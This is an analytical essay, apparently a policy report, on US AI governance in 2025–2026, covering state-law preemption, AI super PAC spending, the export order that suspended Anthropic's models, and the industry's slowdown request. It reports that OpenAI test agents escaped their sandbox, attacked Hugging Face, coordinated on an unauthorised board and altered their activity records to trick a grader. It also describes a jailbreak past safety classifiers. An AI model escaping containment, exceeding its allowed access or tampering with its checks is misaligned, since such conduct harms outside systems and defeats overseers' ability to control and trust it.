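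Three states are too few to answer the question, and their decisions were not independent. Democrats govern all three, their legislators borrowed from each other's bills, and all three acted under federal pressure to leave AI rules to Washington. California also has many AI researchers and safety campaigners because the companies are there, and their support for regulation could hide a real tendency for dependence on the industry to discourage it. The states do show that a government can regulate an industry it relies on when the rules cost companies little, but no governor has yet signed a law that would be expensive for them.

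A market crash would reveal more than another disclosure law about California's willingness to restrain AI companies. Fred Block's theory implies that the state would have more freedom to restrain them after a crash, but Duane Swank's findings on taxes suggest that it would treat them more leniently. With a $35 billion deficit to close, Newsom's successor might be even more eager to please the remaining companies.

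## Industry money, voters and the attempt to override state AI laws

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws. Much of the AI industry has openly asked for it since 2025, so the fight over it is a good test of instrumental power. Fear of losing investment or of China gives a federal government little reason to fight disclosure laws that cost companies little, like California's. If it fights them anyway, lobbying becomes a more likely cause, though a general dislike of regulation would produce much the same behavior.

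### A ten-year ban that lost 99 to 1

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium covered far more than frontier models. In California alone, it threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals, according to The Markup (2025).

Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such a bill, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of federal funding. To get a share of a $500 million broadband fund, states would have to stop regulating AI. The fund averages $10 million per state, which is little money in exchange for giving up the power to regulate a whole field.

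The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals and some technology companies also opposed it.

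Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect a state law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, which mattered to Nashville's music industry. Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the ban on state AI laws, with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

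The vote margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had written because by then nobody gained anything by defending it. Still, the companies lost even though the leaders of both chambers had supported them at the start.

They also lost it despite making the China argument. Cruz told the Senate that China would be pleased by the result. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that conservatives on both sides wanted to beat China. They disagreed about whether that required trusting large technology companies, which many Republicans blamed for suppressing conservative speech on social media. Trump never took a public position, though a push from him might have saved at least the five-year version. The conservative activist Mike Davis claimed to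 have texted Trump advice to stay neutral.

### Pressure without a statute

Five months later, on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on pressure:

- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
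- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some of their remaining broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when consumer protection law overrides state rules about what AI models may output.

Trump's stated reasons included both "trillions of dollars of investments" and a race with adversaries, so they don't help separate the two explanations. But he also told advisers to draft a national law that would leave alone state laws on child safety and most state laws on data centres. A state that restricts data centres reduces AI investment directly, while a state that requires safety documents hardly affects it. A president whose main aim was to protect investment would have picked the opposite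 targets. Perhaps Trump's advisers saw that data centres were unpopular and avoided the fight. If so, voters had more influence over the order than investors did.

The clearest test was in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed a bill much like California's SB 53. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

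Neither fear of lost investment nor fear of China explains that letter well. If every state passed such a law and each cost OpenAI $2 million a year, the total would be $100 million, or about 0.25% of its annualized revenue in late 2026. That weakens the usual defence of the White House's position, which is that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. The defence is stronger for small firms and for laws on hiring or online safety, but the heaviest duties in Fiefia's bill applied only to developers earning at least $500 million a year. Lobbying would explain the letter, though nobody has published evidence that a company asked for it. The dislike of regulation that an Axios source attributed to Trump would also explain it.

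Elsewhere, the pressure had mixed results. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had opposed it. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July, seven months after the order. Legal pressure probably helped to change Colorado's law, but it did not stop states from regulating.

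### From a freeze to a floor

Only Congress could settle the matter, and its proposals became steadily less favorable to the industry. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the override. Fiefia, one of the signers, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

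In July, the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and would bar states from adding new duties in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would not affect general laws, protections for children or states' own purchases of AI.

The tech trade group CCIA argued for a single national standard, citing its chief economist's estimate that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. As in California, the lobbyists argued that government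 needs the industry's money.

In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to require safety testing and prohibit preemption of state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Even a power to block models that is this hard to use would be a stricter kind of rule than any the three states have enacted. But the draft also shows that a company known for supporting regulation may still want to choose which government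 regulates it.

After the midterms, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law does. If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, the July version would stop states from requiring annual audits. Floor preemption would let Illinois keep its annual audits and override only weaker state rules. Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so the industry would lose most of what it wanted from preemption.

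By December 2026, no preemption statute had passed. The Federal Trade Commission had only asked for comments on a proposed statement of its position, and the privacy group EPIC argued that the agency had no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

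### Two networks with opposite aims

While Congress argued over preemption, AI investors and companies spent heavily on the next congressional elections. They used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Public First's fundraising at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to a related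 nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

The first results, in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, were:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
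| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own figures are higher, probably in part because they include state races. The AI industry did not spend this money as a bloc on any count, and more than half of it came from the side that wants stricter rules.

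### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in the 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other AI safety groups brought the total in his favor to nearly $19 million. In June 2026, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member.

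Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the group did not get a friendlier member of Congress. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told both camps that neither would influence those decisions. It also isn't clear that the money caused the defeat. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, and the side backing Bores lost despite spending more than twice as much on the race.

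A committee can also attack one politician to frighten others. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that much of this spending is a signal. He said Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted those politicians to know that it would defend them. If the threat worked, legislators in other states would have decided not to introduce bills, and trackers cannot count bills that were never introduced.

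In this case, the threat seems to have backfired somewhat. Bores told the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) that the race had brought a minor issue to the forefront of politics. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second $25 million donation. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal filings.

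Late in the campaign, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

### Voters against data centres

On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. Democrats also made data centres an issue in statewide races in Texas and Ohio, two hubs of the construction boom, and won. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe the results in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* as a warning to politicians who side with the industry.

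These votes matter to the theory of structural power because the measures, unlike disclosure laws, burden the investment itself. If every community that hosts AI investment felt it had to protect that investment, such measures should have failed.

However, the votes are weaker evidence of what a national government would do. Lindblom's and Block's theories concern officials who expect to be blamed for a slump, but voters decide ballot measures directly, so no official weighs the lost growth. Residents also live beside the building and worry about their energy bills, while shareholders elsewhere collect most of the profit. A single refusal barely slows AI development, because the company can build in the next county. Enough refusals would slow it, but people voting on one site don't have to consider that.

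Polls are less consistent on how much voters care. In March 2026, 57% told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. By election day, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Yet when Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th, even though its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. Part of the difference is timing, since Rogelberg reported the ranking in June, before a summer of AI-enabled hacks. The questions also differ, because people asked directly whether AI matters to them can easily say yes, while a ranking makes them compare it with issues such as the price of food.

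The Democratic victory alone is poor evidence of an AI backlash. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. The ballot measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centres.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17. The higher win rate doesn't show that the money for light regulation worked better, because Leading the Future put much of it into safe seats. Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect.

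Losses are equally hard to interpret. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the money in those races came from the cryptocurrency industry, including $64 million in Ohio alone, and the AI money came from both camps. Committees also spend most where their candidate is in trouble. If $4.8 million raised Graham's vote by three points and Graham still lost, the money had an effect that the result doesn't show. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how the race would have ended without the money.

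Donors may not get the policy they want even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Some of the other winners it supported had no record on AI, so if they later vote as the donors wish, they might have done so without the money.

Campaign money is only one channel of influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, conducted before either network existed. Fifteen described agenda-setting (shaping the problems and solutions that officials discuss), thirteen described direct advocacy, and ten described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that companies would secure weak rules or none. The study helps identify channels to investigate, but it records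 what experts believed and can't show how much any channel changed a law. The newer trackers measure spending far more precisely, but they can't show its effect on laws either.

The preemption fight supports the view that instrumental power is limited. The companies failed when they needed Congress to pass legislation, first with a Republican Congress and then with a bipartisan bill. Their clearest successes, in Utah and Colorado, came with help from the federal executive branch, and neither involved a known campaign donation. This fits Baumgartner's finding that resources rarely predict policy change and that existing policy tends to survive.

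The same tendency will help the industry if the next Congress tries to regulate it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Democrats will hold 56 seats, so 41 of the 44 Republicans can block a bill, and Trump could veto whatever passed. But a deadlock in Washington would also leave in force the California, New York and Illinois laws that Leading the Future was founded to override.

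## The June 2026 order that suspended Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, while Congress was still debating AI bills, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreigners from using its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This forced the company to switch both off for everyone that night. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

### Four days on the market

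In April, Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a small group of organisations. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company wanted defenders to repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), officials approved a later list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

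On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards. On June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

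The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, who still advised Trump, said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the technique had led Fable to find some software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same code. The company had an interest in playing the problem down. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted, though Anthropic had given her the report.

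The White House and Anthropic also disagree about what happened on June 12. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. Either way, Anthropic kept Fable on sale until 5:21 p.m., when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warning of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

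### Why using a chatbot counted as an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Under the Commerce Department's interpretation, if a French engineer visiting Boston asked Fable a question, Anthropic was exporting technology to France. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it could comply only by cutting off all users.

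Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that they also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments.

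The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Users also never receive the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

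The department's best answer is that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law did not clearly cover remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, a week before the department lifted the controls.

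### What Anthropic gave in return

On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable. Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could use Fable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also made four promises:

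- Government testers will get early access to major new models and their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic acknowledged that some of this was not new, since it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. None of the promises limits what the company may train.

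The order was a limit on release, the third rung of restraint, and a severe one because it removed products already on sale. Like most such limits, it left development largely alone, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. But it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, including people who needed them for their work. The June 26 letter let them use Mythos again. A year-long ban on these employees might have slowed Anthropic's research more than the lost sales did.

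### The request to OpenAI

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the testing but objected to the government "picking the customers", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

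| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Government measure | Binding order after release | Request before release |
| Restriction began | June 12 | June 26 |
| Limited access | From June 26, over 100 organisations (Mythos only) | From June 26, 20 partners |
| Public release | July 1 (Fable only) | Set for July 9 |

After OpenAI announced the July launch, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), citing Trump's executive order of June 2, which rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse, because it had just seen the government take a rival's models off the market. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary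 process.

### Why the controls ended so soon

The simplest explanation for the reversal is that Anthropic fixed the problem. The day after the order, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once the company did so, which makes the reversal look less like a change of mind than Chatham House's "U-turn" suggests. The OpenAI case supports this, because OpenAI also waited about two weeks while the Commerce Department's testing centre examined its model, though it had no comparable quarrel with the administration.

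Officials reportedly insisted at first on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. They then settled for a classifier that stopped one known technique. According to Anthropic, the government's testers judged the original safeguards to be extremely strong. The government either learned that the danger was smaller than it had feared or accepted more risk to end the dispute.

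Commercial pressure could explain why the government settled. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University asked in The National (2026) why any company would rely on American models that the government could withdraw at any moment. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If he is right, this is structural power of the kind Lindblom described, but no official gave this as the reason.

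Pressure from allies looks less important. The European Union lost its promised access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned leaders at the G7 summit not to splinter over AI rules. But the partial return gave access only to American organisations, and foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos after June 30.

Lutnick said the approval would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as Gokkoyun (2026) reported. Rivalry with China could equally explain why the government lifted the controls (to stay ahead) and why it imposed them (for fear of Chinese access), so the episode shows little about how much rivalry mattered. The best-supported account is that officials always meant the ban to be short and accepted a reasonable fix when Anthropic offered one. They may have accepted it sooner because a long ban would have been expensive.

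### One company is easier to stop than an industry

The government issued the order against a company that investors valued at $965 billion and that was preparing to go public. So dependence on AI investment does not prevent officials from acting against a leading company. But the order did the country little harm, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models or those of its American rivals.

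Suppose customers would have spent $100 on Fable. If the government suspends only Fable, they might spend $80 of that on other American models, and the American industry would lose $20. If the government suspends every comparable American model, customers would have to go without or buy Chinese ones, and the American industry could lose most of the $100. Anthropic loses a great deal in both cases, but the government has far more reason to worry in the second.

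Anthropic also had a poor outside option, to use Culpepper and Reinke's term. Like Wells Fargo in 2008, it needed its home government's goodwill. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility from the administration or the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed Anthropic's share offering.

The voluntary 30-day review in the June 2 executive order, by comparison, applied to the whole industry, and lobbying reportedly cut it from 90 days. Companies had weeks to weaken that measure, but Anthropic had an afternoon to fight the order that targeted only its models.

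### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, after talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government had never before applied that designation to an American company.

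The Pentagon punished Anthropic for placing limits on its own model, so this was not restraint in the sense of making AI development safer or slower. The contract was worth up to $200 million, a little more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the designation also threatened its business with defence contractors.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), a federal judge in California ruled in August that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2-1. The majority said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter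 Claude to prevent uses the company disliked, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November.

Several facts suggest that the June order was not simply retaliation against Anthropic. The government had approved much of Anthropic's earlier Mythos list and, according to a source close to the company, did not object when told of Fable's release. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and officials also intervened when OpenAI built a model of similar ability. There is some evidence for retaliation, however. Hegseth celebrated the order, and Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The California ruling also makes a retaliatory motive more plausible, although it concerned a different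 department.

Hostility toward Anthropic therefore explains how the government intervened better than it explains why. A company on better terms with the White House might have received a longer deadline and a fuller explanation. But the companies' own choices caused part of the difference in treatment, since OpenAI agreed to a limited release and Anthropic kept Fable on sale.

### Regulation by private letter

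In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) describe how presidents increasingly regulate the economy directly, using emergency, national security and foreign affairs powers instead of asking Congress to pass a law. They attribute this partly to deadlock in Congress and partly to courts, which defer more to presidents than to agencies. They argue that the results are less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A president can also choose which interest groups to hear, whereas an agency writing a rule must normally let everyone affected comment.

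*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies its criticism to the June order, although the order does not fit the paper's definition exactly because it came from a department using its own export powers. The criticism fits well. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had to ask Lutnick what evidence and legal authority he had relied on. The terms changed twice in 18 days. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call, but Amazon could reach the Treasury Secretary within hours, unlike Fable's ordinary users.

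Officials still have good reason to act fast, because writing a regulation takes months and a jailbreak that really gave the public Mythos's hacking skills could do serious damage within days. They can undo a mistaken suspension in weeks, but not an attack on a bank or a power grid. This justifies a power to suspend a model at once, but not keeping the reasons secret or having no published standard for when the suspension ends.

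Anthropic agreed in its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law. Executives who had backed Trump's deregulation also began asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a mandatory review of frontier models before release, but considers the Commerce Department's testing centre too small to do it systematically. The centre's budget is $15 million, about what Anthropic took in every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

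## The companies' request for a slowdown and the White House refusal in September 2026

Three months after the June order against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to help slow down the whole industry, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the request the next day, which suggests that lobbying by frontier companies does not decide American policy.

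### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They expected to find answers to the exercises at Hugging Face, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, and they altered records of their own activity to trick the automated grader.

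OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra. The attack did little economic damage, but it gave advocates of a slowdown a concrete example.

Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

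### What Amodei asked for

In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one in July but more capable could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted capabilities to improve more slowly but did not propose halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

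The plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees have, so that outsiders could check its safety claims. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection against theft, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

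Anthropic immediately committed to using outside evaluators and asked governments to require them at other companies. Outside testing is the second rung of restraint, while limits on the rate of progress are the fourth and strictest. According to Holland & Knight, such limits could cover the computing power used in training, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that regulating every American frontier company would be the most effective method, because it would also bind those that refused to cooperate.

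Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Mint. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, Garekar reported.

### Why slowing down together might be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves so that prices rise, a court can rule the deal illegal without examining its effects. If they run a joint project with a legitimate purpose, the court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could look like a deal to cut output, in which case a safety motive would probably not make it legal.

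Amodei therefore asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities already allow companies to share information about cyber threats.

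These positions conflict less than they seem to. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a 2014 government policy statement covers exchanging technical information about attacks, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw without an exemption, but they may well need one to agree to limit the pace of development. A federal rule that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that follow a rule are not making an agreement with each other.

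### Trump, Sacks, Huang and Congress

Reporters asked Trump about the proposal on September 13 at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but complained of "negative forces" warning about things that would not happen.

The next day, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over the loudspeaker, Trump called the warnings a hoax and said that prudence did not mean "we're going to stop an industry", according to Raj's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (2026). Trump also wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president.

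David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, instead told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting a cartel and of seeking rules for competitors who were not at the frontier. He also said they had selfish reasons for caution, since a serious cyberattack by their products could expose them to enormous lawsuits. Huang likewise said that pausing and pacing were voluntary choices for any company that felt out of control.

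Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it", but antitrust law may prohibit such an agreement. Either company could still slow down alone, though it would risk losing customers to the other.

Congressional leaders disagreed. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that rushed rules could help China, though he wanted to meet with the industry to agree on safeguards. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, went further than Amodei and demanded a full pause on self-improving AI. Some Republicans also wanted to act. Senator Ted Cruz discussed legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked Johnson for a special session. But the House was in recess until early November, and Congress passed nothing before the midterms.

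### A "morally binding" accord

On the morning of September 29, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He then gathered the executives at the White House and, after lunch, announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed.

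Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Arab News' *Trump hails ‘morally binding’ AI self-regulation pledge*. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also describes the accord as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Trump also proposed a ten-member AI safety board, according to Kumar's *Trump’s AI summit* (2026).

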